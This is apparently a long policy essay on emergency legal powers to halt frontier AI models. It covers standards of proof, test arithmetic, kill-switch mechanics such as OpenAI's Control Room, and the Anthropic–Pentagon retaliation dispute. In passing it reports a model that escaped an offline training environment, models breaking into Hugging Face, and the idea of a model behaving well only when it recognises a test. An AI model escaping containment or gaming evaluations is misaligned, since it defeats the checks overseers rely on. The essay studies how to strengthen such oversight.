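Lawyers call the required strength of evidence the standard of proof, and American law has several. A police officer can stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts but can fall well short of a 50% likelihood. In most civil lawsuits, the claimant must show that its claim is more likely true than not. To commit a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will, the state needs clear and convincing evidence, meaning its claim must be highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Broadly, the state needs stronger evidence to take more away from someone, or to take it away for longer.

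The same reasoning applies to halt orders. On the invented figures used earlier (1 unit of harm a day against 50 prevented), a halt of *d* days is justified only if the chance of danger is above *d* / (*d* + 50), which is about 9% for five days, 50% for fifty days and 64% for ninety. Something like reasonable suspicion would be enough for the first few days, but to keep a model offline for two months, officials would have to show that it was more likely dangerous than not.

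The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't set a standard of proof, and the Secretary's determination would be enough for an order of any length. The FRONTIER Act requires more evidence for a final order than for a provisional one, which is right. But a provisional order can last 45 days, and on the invented figures, a halt that long would require a 47% chance of danger. A "preliminary determination" might be made when the chance is much lower.

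These thresholds depend heavily on how bad the danger is. If a halt would prevent 1,000 units of harm rather than 50, a 45-day order would need only about a 4% chance of danger. An official who wants a long halt on weak evidence therefore has a reason to describe the worst possible outcome. Courts should ask for evidence of the size of the harm as well as its probability.

### What a positive test result means

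Suppose people raise concerns about 10,000 models, and 1% of these models are dangerous. (There are far fewer frontier models than that, but large numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.) A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

The test catches 90 of the 100 dangerous models but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A model with a positive result therefore has about a 15% chance of being dangerous (90 out of 585), not 90%. Most positive results are false because harmless models are so much more common.

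Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. A dangerous model is 18 times as likely as a harmless one to test positive (90% divided by 5%), so a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 18, from 1:99 to 18:99. A second positive result multiplies the odds by 18 again, raising the chance of danger to about 77%, if the two tests are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

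Tests often share flaws, though. Two teams might both mistake a model for a skilled hacker because it can find bugs that are already public. Suppose a flaw like this causes half of the first test's false alarms, and the second test repeats that half. Two positive results then mean only a 24% chance of danger. If the second test repeated every result of the first, the chance would stay at 15%.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance of danger | Longest worthwhile halt |
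|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | Half a day |
| One positive | 90 | 495 | 15% | 9 days |
| Two positives, independent tests | 81 | 25 | 77% | 164 days |
| Two positives, shared flaw | 81 | 260 | 24% | 16 days |
| A positive, then a negative, independent tests | 9 | 470 | 2% | 1 day |

The last column uses the 50-to-1 figures. One positive test could justify switching a model off for about a week, which should be long enough to run a second test. If the second test is negative, officials should lift the order almost at once. The second test provides much weaker evidence if its team reuses the first team's prompts, software or assumptions instead of starting from scratch.

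Tests that share a flaw can also miss dangerous models. If officials act when either of two tests is positive, independent tests miss only 1 of the 100 dangerous models, but tests with the same blind spot miss 10, as many as a single test. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could create such a blind spot.

The least certain number in the example is the 1% of flagged models assumed to be dangerous. If the share were 10%, one positive result would mean a 67% chance of danger. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be less than 2%. Nobody knows the real share, because there are few frontier models and most concerns about them never reach the public. An official who relies on a positive test is assuming some starting figure, and a judge could require the official to state it. That figure should be higher when the concern comes from a source that has often been right.

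### Who could supply evidence within hours

A company can usually explain an alarm about its own model fastest, because it has the activity logs and its engineers know what the model was supposed to be doing. OpenAI already expects its staff to explain an alarm within 30 minutes. But a company also has the strongest motive to find a harmless explanation.

Government testers are a useful check on the company if they have prepared. The Commerce Department's testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute could try to reproduce a reported jailbreak in an afternoon if they already had access to the model and working tests. They would need longer to find out what else the technique can make the model do. If they had to negotiate access first, their results would come too late for the initial decision.

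Independent evaluators tend to work more slowly. METR warns that its time-horizon measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all, because its capacity is limited. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that METR's recent study of Anthropic took months. Evaluators like these could help more with deciding whether to extend an order than whether to issue it.

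A whistleblower can alert officials within minutes, perhaps to something the company would prefer not to disclose. Many insiders are worried enough to speak publicly, including the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier". But a general fear about AI is not evidence about a particular model, and one employee may have incomplete information or a grudge. Officials could respond to an unsupported tip by ordering the company to preserve its logs and answer specific questions, then issue a halt if the answers were unsatisfactory.

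### Why evidence about a training run stays inside the company

Customers and rivals can test a model once it is on sale, but while it is in training, its weights, scoring programs and logs are on computers that the company owns or rents. Outsiders might be able to infer from a data centre's electricity use that a large run is under way, but not what the model is learning. Hawley's bill calls for proposals to monitor hardware use continuously, but such monitoring would have the same limit.

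METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example of what outsiders miss. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, the test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists can be that wrong without inside access, an official with only public information is unlikely to judge a training run accurately.

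Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its own pace of progress. The company's reason has some merit, since publishing the details could speed up the race that worries people. In a dispute over a halt order, a judge could read such evidence in private, but that might not settle much, because METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR had unusual access, and its estimate of the speed-up still ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times.

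Officials could compel a company to hand over its records. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic. But companies usually get days or weeks to answer a subpoena and can contest it in court. For emergencies, a law could allow a halt of a few days if a company refused to open its logs. To keep officials from inventing a refusal, the law would have to specify which logs they could demand and give the company a realistic number of hours to produce them. The halt would end when the company handed over the logs, unless they gave officials a reason to extend it.

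## How quickly a halt can be carried out

A halt order normally goes to the model's developer, and a well-prepared developer can stop some kinds of work in under a minute. If the developer refuses, or doesn't control the computers running the model, officials have to turn to cloud companies, data centres and finally electricity suppliers. These routes are slower and disrupt more activity unrelated to the danger.

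### From the official to the engineer

Anthropic received the June letter early on a Friday evening and had about 90 minutes to comply. Before a company can switch off a model, someone there has to see the letter, confirm that it is genuine, work out which models and customers it covers, and get approval from a manager who can take a major product offline.

Officials can shorten most of this before an emergency by agreeing with each company on a contact who is always on call, a standard form for orders and a way to authenticate them. Companies should authenticate even urgent orders, because a convincing forgery would be an easy way to take a competitor offline. Clear wording also saves time. Anthropic had to work out for itself how to obey the June letter without knowing which of its users were foreign.

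### Inside the company

Large models run on many computers at once, so unplugging one machine would not stop them, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. OpenAI has built a central system, called Control Room, to stop its research jobs. It covers training, evaluation and data processing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives 35 seconds as the time from the halt instruction until a job's output stops.

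A running job must repeatedly request model output from OpenAI's servers. When the company's monitoring system flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the servers refuse the job's next request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds, a delay that 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes to the servers briefly storing permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

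Because the servers make this check, it works even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the November document, adds that frontier research also stops if Control Room fails. That is a sensible default for research, where a false alarm mostly just delays work. It would be riskier for a model that hospitals rely on, because a fault in the switch would cut off their access.

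OpenAI took much longer to stop a training run on 20 September, after the model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. An agency that plans to rely on a company's emergency switch would be wise to test it in unannounced drills.

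The 35-second figure applies only to research. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with its own means of taking models offline. The best evidence of how quickly a public service can be halted is from June, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone on the evening the letter arrived.

### Cloud companies and data centres

A developer can switch off only the copies it controls. In a Brown University white paper published in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model's weights, adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted model or the hardware.

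An order to the developer would achieve nothing in this case. The firm would probably also earn too little from the system for the AI Kill Switch Act to apply.

Officials could ask the cloud provider to disconnect the firm or cancel its credentials, or ask the data centre's operator to shut down the facility. If the operator refused or nobody could reach it, a court could order it to act, but this would take time. Officials could also try to make network companies cut the data centre off from the internet, but they would have to reach many private companies, and Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to compel them ill-suited, untested or both.

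Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it. Officials would save time if developers kept a list of everyone who held licensed weights and where they ran them. Developers could also reserve the right in each licence to shut the model down remotely, so that an order to the developer would be effective again.

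### Electricity as a last resort

Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully stop a model by cutting its power. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, and that the people who wrote them didn't have in mind a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away.

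Officials might eventually obtain a court order to disconnect the site. Colgan and colleagues therefore conclude that if private companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. They call cutting power from the grid a weak backstop at best.

A lawful order to the electricity company might not halt a data centre, because backup power can keep it running. This happened in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Officials would still need the operator to switch off its generators and batteries, either voluntarily or under a court order. Addressing the order to the operator from the start would avoid going through the electricity company first.

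Cutting power to a data centre can also affect people far away. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million customers. Giving the grid operator time to prepare would probably reduce the disruption, but it would use up some of the time that an emergency order is supposed to save.

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They are probably right, but officials who act outside the law have no statutory deadline for restoring power, and courts have no legal standard to hold them to. A narrow legal authority written in advance would be safer, even if nobody ever used it.

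### Beyond the reach of a domestic order

A government cannot recall model weights that a developer has already published. When Hugging Face's engineers ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines in July, its developer could not have switched off their copy, even if a government had ordered it to. The US government might be able to stop American cloud companies from hosting a published model. That would make the model harder to use for people without suitable hardware, but people with their own hardware could keep running it.

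A US order also has little force over a foreign company that runs its own model in a foreign data centre. The US government could order an American developer to shut down its overseas servers, but to stop a foreign developer it would need the help of the other country's government. That government may disagree about the danger or suspect that the United States wants to hold back a competitor.

According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a partial solution in 2024: AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need to be harder to get around, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. These chips could stop a model abroad, but they would also make a halt easier to abuse. An official could shut down a disliked company by quietly not renewing its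 licence, and the company might have no order to challenge in court.

### Restrict, slow, suspend or stop

A sudden halt does the most harm to users who have built their work around the model, as Legion LegalTech had with Fable. A hospital that used a model to sort urgent cases would need enough staff ready to take over.

Graduated orders reduce this harm by giving officials milder options than a full shutdown. Researchers have studied how to respond to dangerous models already in use since at least *Deployment corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents when precautions before release fall short. An emergency law could provide four kinds of order:

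- restrict, which cuts off certain users or disables certain abilities
- slow, which limits how many requests the model handles
- suspend, which takes the model offline for a fixed period but keeps it ready to return
- stop, which ends a training run or withdraws a model with no planned return

Restrictions can be very precise. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account. In June, Commerce also ended up with a restriction, letting approved organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. If it had started with that restriction, those organisations could have continued their defensive security work while officials investigated the flaw in Fable.

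Slowing a model works best against harm that builds up over many actions. The July attack on Hugging Face took two and a half days. At a tenth of that speed, it would have taken 25 days, which would have given investigators much longer to trace it. But slowing does little good if a single answer could help someone make a weapon.

A milder order also needs less evidence. On the invented figures used earlier, an eighteen-day halt requires about a 26% chance of danger. A restriction that did a tenth as much harm (1.8 units over eighteen days) but prevented only half as much (25 units) would require about a 7% chance (1.8 divided by 26.8). Officials with weak evidence could therefore start with a restriction and move to a suspension if further tests supported it.

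OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the July attack, the company paused its own frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each could resume. It gave priority to safety and alignment research as it moved work to more secure systems. A government order could make similar exceptions for engineers trying to fix the problem. The June order made no such exception for Anthropic's foreign staff.

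But mild orders attract less attention. An official who would not dare shut down a popular product might slow it for months, and its users might blame the developer. Restrictions and slowdowns should therefore require written reasons and an end date, as suspensions do.

### How much time a legal check would add

People who want to remove legal checks from an emergency power usually argue that there is no time for them. Whether this is true depends on how long the rest of the process takes. The table shows how much a one-hour review before the order takes effect would add in four cases. The first three use the times above, and the last assumes, for illustration, that it takes three days to make an unwilling data-centre operator comply.

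| Case | Time to stop without review | Time with a one-hour review | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research job, automatic stop | 35 seconds | About 1 hour | About 100-fold |
| Anthropic's deadline in June | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 67% |
| OpenAI's manual stop in September, after staff acknowledged the alert | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 40% |
| Unwilling data-centre operator | 72 hours | 73 hours | 1% |

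Removing the review would save very little time in the last case, because carrying out the order is by far the slowest step. Officials would do better to find out in advance who operates the hardware and which court could compel the operator. In the first case the review takes nearly all the time, so the argument for halting first and reviewing afterwards is much stronger. But a company that has built a 35-second switch and watches its models closely may well use the switch before any official has drafted an order.

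The review can add less than an hour even in the middle two cases, because part of it can happen while the company prepares to comply. In June, a judge could have started reading the government's evidence when the letter went out, while Anthropic worked out how to obey it. If the judge had ruled within the 90 minutes, the review would not have delayed the shutdown. This works only if the company prepares during the review and a judge is available on a Friday evening.

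Detecting a problem earlier could save far more time than skipping an hour-long review. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. That is a large continuing expense, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to cut it unless a law requires the monitoring.

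## Retaliation against companies and the rules meant to prevent it

An official can use a halt power to retaliate against a company by issuing an order, threatening one, or enforcing a genuine rule against that company alone. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from one model. Each day offline would cost it about $137 million in revenue, so an eighteen-day halt like the one in June would cost about $2.5 billion. Some customers who switched to a rival during the halt would not come back.

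Threatening a halt has much smaller downsides for the official than ordering one. If the company sees a 10% chance of such a halt, it has reason to make concessions worth up to about $250 million to avoid it. It might provide free computing power, accept a worse contract or stay silent about a policy it dislikes. There would be no order for a court to review, and both sides would probably call the result cooperation.

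Selective enforcement is the easiest of these abuses to defend in public, because everything officials say about the danger can be true.

The best-documented dispute over whether the government retaliated against an AI company involves a national-security power other than an emergency power to halt frontier AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about its reasons for doing so.

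### The contract dispute

US defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next.

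On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to force a company to supply the military with something that endangers it. On 26 February, Dario Amodei publicly refused on Anthropic's behalf.

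The next afternoon, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting.

The Pentagon completed the paperwork on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received such a designation before. The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws:

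- Section 3252 of the defence code, which Congress first passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system.
- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a much wider range of technology products.

Both laws require an official to state in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. According to Just Security, the designation process covers purchases for a small set of highly sensitive systems and is not a power to impose sanctions. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit appeals court, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California on 9 March.

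### The government's defence

The government argued mainly that a supplier must not control how the military fights. CGTN (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". If a supplier's terms forbid a lawful use, commanders may discover mid-operation that they cannot rely on the tool. Officials said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. They also said the company had told them in December 2025 that the military would have to call it in real time to request an exception.

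Officials also argued on technical grounds that Anthropic could alter a future version of Claude in ways that tests might miss, because nobody can fully inspect a large model. Anthropic trains its own values into Claude, and the commercial version had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Officials said that declining to buy Claude would not solve the problem, because the model could still reach the Pentagon through a subcontractor.

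The government denied punishing Anthropic for its speech. It argued that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when it refused the contract term. Officials said they would have seen the same risk if the company had kept quiet, and they continued negotiating after its public criticism. They also argued that judges should defer to the military's predictions about security, and that Anthropic had a fair chance to object because it could ask for reconsideration afterwards.

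Some outsiders found parts of this persuasive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates real operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An analysis in the legal publication Lawfare accepts that there were concerns about Claude's reliability but concludes that the designation went beyond the statute.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but not to forbid unrelated companies to deal with Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply buy elsewhere, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government soon stopped defending the wider ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recounts that Justice Department lawyers said contractors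 could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban.

### Two courts and two answers

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the circuit judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during an active conflict.

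On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial, finding that the important facts were undisputed. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then show that it would have done the same anyway.

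Lin relied heavily on officials' own words. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance". Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations, also wrote the memo assessing the risk. In it, he said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal, even though the designation treated Anthropic as a suspected saboteur.

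She also found that Michael was wrong to warn in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, because the company cannot access or shut down models on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if officials had shown it the memo first. Lin held that the failure to give notice violated due process, and that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

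In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He found no due-process violation because officials had promptly told Anthropic their reasons and then let it respond, a sequence the 2018 Act allows in urgent cases. He rejected the First Amendment claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

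The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. One law uses the terms "adversary" and "subvert", while the other uses "any person" and "manipulate", which better fit a company that openly builds restrictions into its product. The wording doesn't explain why the judges disagreed about motive, since the First Amendment is the same in both courts. But Lin considered the president's post and the boycott together with the designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work.

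Lin's argument about the boycott is stronger, because the government was not willing to defend any security purpose for it. The D.C. Circuit's view is easier to accept when applied only to the exclusion, since any buyer might reject a supplier that limits lawful use. But formally declaring a supplier a national-security risk goes much further than rejecting it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic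 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the Act's legislative history points to threats different from the one the judges accepted.

The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The September ruling does not revive the government-wide ban or the boycott.

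### Stop-work orders against offshore wind farms

The Trump administration has also used emergency-style orders against offshore wind, an industry the president openly dislikes. In April 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on Empire Wind, off New York, saying the previous administration had rushed its approval. It lifted the order a month later, after talks with Governor Kathy Hochul, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum welcomed what he called her willingness to move forward on gas pipelines. Hochul's office denied making a deal, but the episode shows how easily an official can link a halt to an unrelated demand.

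In August 2025, the department turned to national security as its reason for stopping Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, but did not explain the security concern. The developer was losing more than $2 million a day. A federal judge, Royce Lamberth, allowed work to resume after 31 days.

On 22 December the department suspended five projects, including Revolution Wind and Empire Wind. This time it cited classified Pentagon reports about turbines interfering with radar. The developers sued separately, and four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, let all five projects resume between 12 January and 2 February 2026. The developers waited 21 to 42 days for relief, even though they won every case.

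In these preliminary rulings, the judges could examine whether the stated reason fitted the order without having to decide what officials really wanted. Radar interference comes mainly from turbines in operation, yet the government let Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, keep running its finished turbines while it stopped workers from completing the rest. Judges could also review the orders even though the reports were secret, because they could read classified material in private.

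A judge would find it harder to rule on an order halting an AI model than on one halting a wind farm. Agencies grant a wind farm's permits after years of study, and a few more weeks of construction seldom create a new danger. With a model, officials could say, sometimes correctly, that one more day online might be disastrous.

### The law on coercion and pretext

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on a group's business partners. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurers over illegal policies that the NRA, a gun-rights group, had endorsed. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other violations if they stopped working with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may criticise a group and enforce the law against insurers, but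 they may not use their regulatory power to make insurers punish the group for its views, even when some of the insurers' policies are illegal, as they were here.

The same rule would apply if an official told a cloud company to stop serving an AI developer that had criticised the government, or face trouble over its permits. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's claim that its dispute with Anthropic involved no speech.

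*Vullo* protects companies only when officials are punishing speech. A developer that faced a halt because it refused to sell the government shares, or because it competed with a president's friend, would need a different and probably weaker legal claim. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an official could also describe a halt that followed failed negotiations as a response to the company's refusal to accept a safety condition, whatever the company had said in public.

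In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a government decision could not stand because its stated reason was contrived. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

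Officials are still allowed to have a preference before they see the evidence, and to have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. Courts look for a serious mismatch between the explanation and what happened. Lin found one in the Pentagon's timing, because Michael finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation. In a halt case, similar evidence might be a draft order written before the test that supposedly prompted it.

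Retaliation is much harder to prove when a company's model has a real flaw. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that probable cause for an arrest usually defeats a claim that the arrest was retaliatory. It made an exception for people who can show that police don't arrest others for the same conduct. If courts applied this reasoning to halt orders, a company's best evidence would be that the government hadn't halted a rival's model with the same flaw.

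### Why motive takes months to prove

Evidence of motive is mostly in officials' emails, messages and memories, but judges normally review an agency's decision using the file the agency supplies. A company must show strong signs of bad faith before it can demand more. Even the official file can arrive late. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received one determination 16 days after the date on the document. Court review can also be slow. The Supreme Court ruled on the census question 15 months after Ross announced it.

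Anthropic had unusually good evidence of retaliation because the president and Hegseth had expressed their anger publicly. Lin's final ruling on motive still came 171 days after the lawsuit was filed, and the D.C. Circuit disagreed with her 29 days later. A more disciplined official would have left less evidence by writing a dry memo about software vulnerabilities and saying nothing in public.

Some officials also have several motives at once. A Commerce official might sincerely fear a jailbreak, resent the company and hope its competitor wins a contract. Even the official may not know which motive was decisive.

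Temporary relief can come sooner, as it did for Anthropic and the wind developers. But the June order lasted only eighteen days, and a halt can do most of its damage before a judge issues even a temporary ruling. A halt law therefore needs rules that limit retaliation without requiring proof of motive.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss | Delay before an order |
|---|---|---|---|
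| Equal treatment | An order against one company for a flaw that its rivals share | A campaign against a whole industry; a model with no equal | None if officials test rivals afterwards, or up to several days if they test first |
| Written reasons | Missing or changing explanations | A carefully written false reason | Under an hour for a short statement |
| Two officials | One person's grudge or mistake | Pressure from a superior they share | Minutes if both are on call |
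| Independent agency | Orders from the White House | The agency's own bias | None with staff on duty, or hours for a vote |
| Compensation | Careless or overlong halts | Officials who don't mind spending public money | None directly, though officials may hesitate |

The delays are rough estimates for a government that has prepared.

### Equal treatment of equal models

An equal-treatment rule would require officials to treat models alike if they have the same dangerous ability and similar safeguards. Anthropic included a version in its June framework. The simplest way to apply the rule in an emergency would be to let officials issue an order against one model immediately, then give government testers perhaps three days to run the same test on its closest rivals. If a rival did equally badly, officials would have to extend the order to it, explain a relevant difference between the models,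 or lift the original order.

This would have exposed the central weakness in the Pentagon's case. The government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It would also have forced Commerce to answer the similar objection that Anthropic raised in June.

Officials could comply with an equal-treatment rule by halting the company's rivals too, which would turn one needless halt into several. They would face opposition from all of those companies and their customers, which would often make them reconsider. The prospect of such opposition did not stop the Interior Department from suspending five wind projects together in December. Equal treatment protects a company from being singled out, but it does little to protect an unpopular industry.

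The rule is also hard to apply to the most capable model in the world, because it may have no equal for months. And officials could choose a test that only their target would fail. Congress could reduce that risk by having testers choose the tests before anyone knows which model will face an order, and by setting a margin within which two scores count as equal.

### Written reasons

Written reasons help mainly by committing the government to an explanation early. Courts generally judge an agency's decision on the explanation it gave at the time, so officials cannot easily replace a bad reason with a better one later. This matters because officials' explanations can change. In the Pentagon's case, Michael swore on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but he dropped the claim in his next declaration a week later.

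That case also shows how officials can satisfy such a rule with boilerplate. Hegseth stated in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered any. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none contained the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. Lin identified these failures almost six months later.

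An emergency law could require a shorter but more specific explanation. Before an order takes effect, an official could write one page stating what the model did, who tested it, and which milder measure would be inadequate and why. This would take less than an hour, and the official could write part of it while the company prepared to comply. A fuller explanation could follow within a few days.

A careful official can still write a convincing false reason. Michael's reference to the company's hostility in the press became some of Lin's best evidence, and the next official will know to leave such remarks out. Written reasons would also fail to reveal a threat that never leads to an order, unless the law required officials to record every request that a company restrict or delay a model. If a congressional committee received those records within a week, officials would find it harder to extract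 favours quietly.

### Agreement of two officials

Requiring a second signature takes little effort or time. It would stop an official acting alone out of spite, and might catch a simple mistake, such as an order that names the wrong model. It works only if the second official can safely refuse to sign.

The Pentagon's rules already required a joint recommendation from two senior officials, and Hegseth obtained one. But both officials worked for him, and he had publicly called his decision final before they made their recommendation. The rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, a different under secretary, wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

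Requiring approval from another department would help, but less than it might appear, because two departments that answer to the same president can supply each other with reasons. In the census case, the Justice Department's request gave Ross his pretext. In December 2025, the Interior Department relied on reports from the Pentagon.

A better rule would require agreement from a technical official who had not negotiated with the company and whom the department ordering the halt could not dismiss. The official would have to decide before anyone announced the order. An official who refused to sign should be able to send their reasons to Congress, so that overruling them would at least be politically risky.

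### An independent agency

An independent agency is meant to prevent the president from forcing a halt by threatening to dismiss officials who refuse to order one. For decades, Congress protected the heads of many agencies by letting the president remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but in *Seila Law* (2020) it rejected it for an agency with substantial executive power and a single director.

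*Trump v. Slaughter* put the 1935 precedent in question. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. In September the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case. At the December hearing, most justices appeared to favour the president.

*Humphrey's Executor* was a weak foundation for an AI halt agency in any event. The Court upheld the commissioners' protection from removal because it regarded their work as partly legislative and partly judicial, but shutting down a company's product overnight is clearly an executive power. A halt law should therefore not depend on a commissioner being able to defy the president and keep the job.

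Congress could still require such an agency to have members from both parties, serving fixed terms, and to publish its votes. These requirements would make interference more visible, even if they could not prevent it. The chair could issue an order alone to save time, and the full commission could vote within two days. The agency might have its own biases, particularly if it hired most of its staff from one of the companies it regulated.

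A federal judge is much harder to pressure, because the president cannot dismiss one. Congress could also require evidence from testers outside the government before officials extended an order. That would limit the president's influence over the evidence, but the officials making the decision would still not be independent.

### Compensation for wrongful orders

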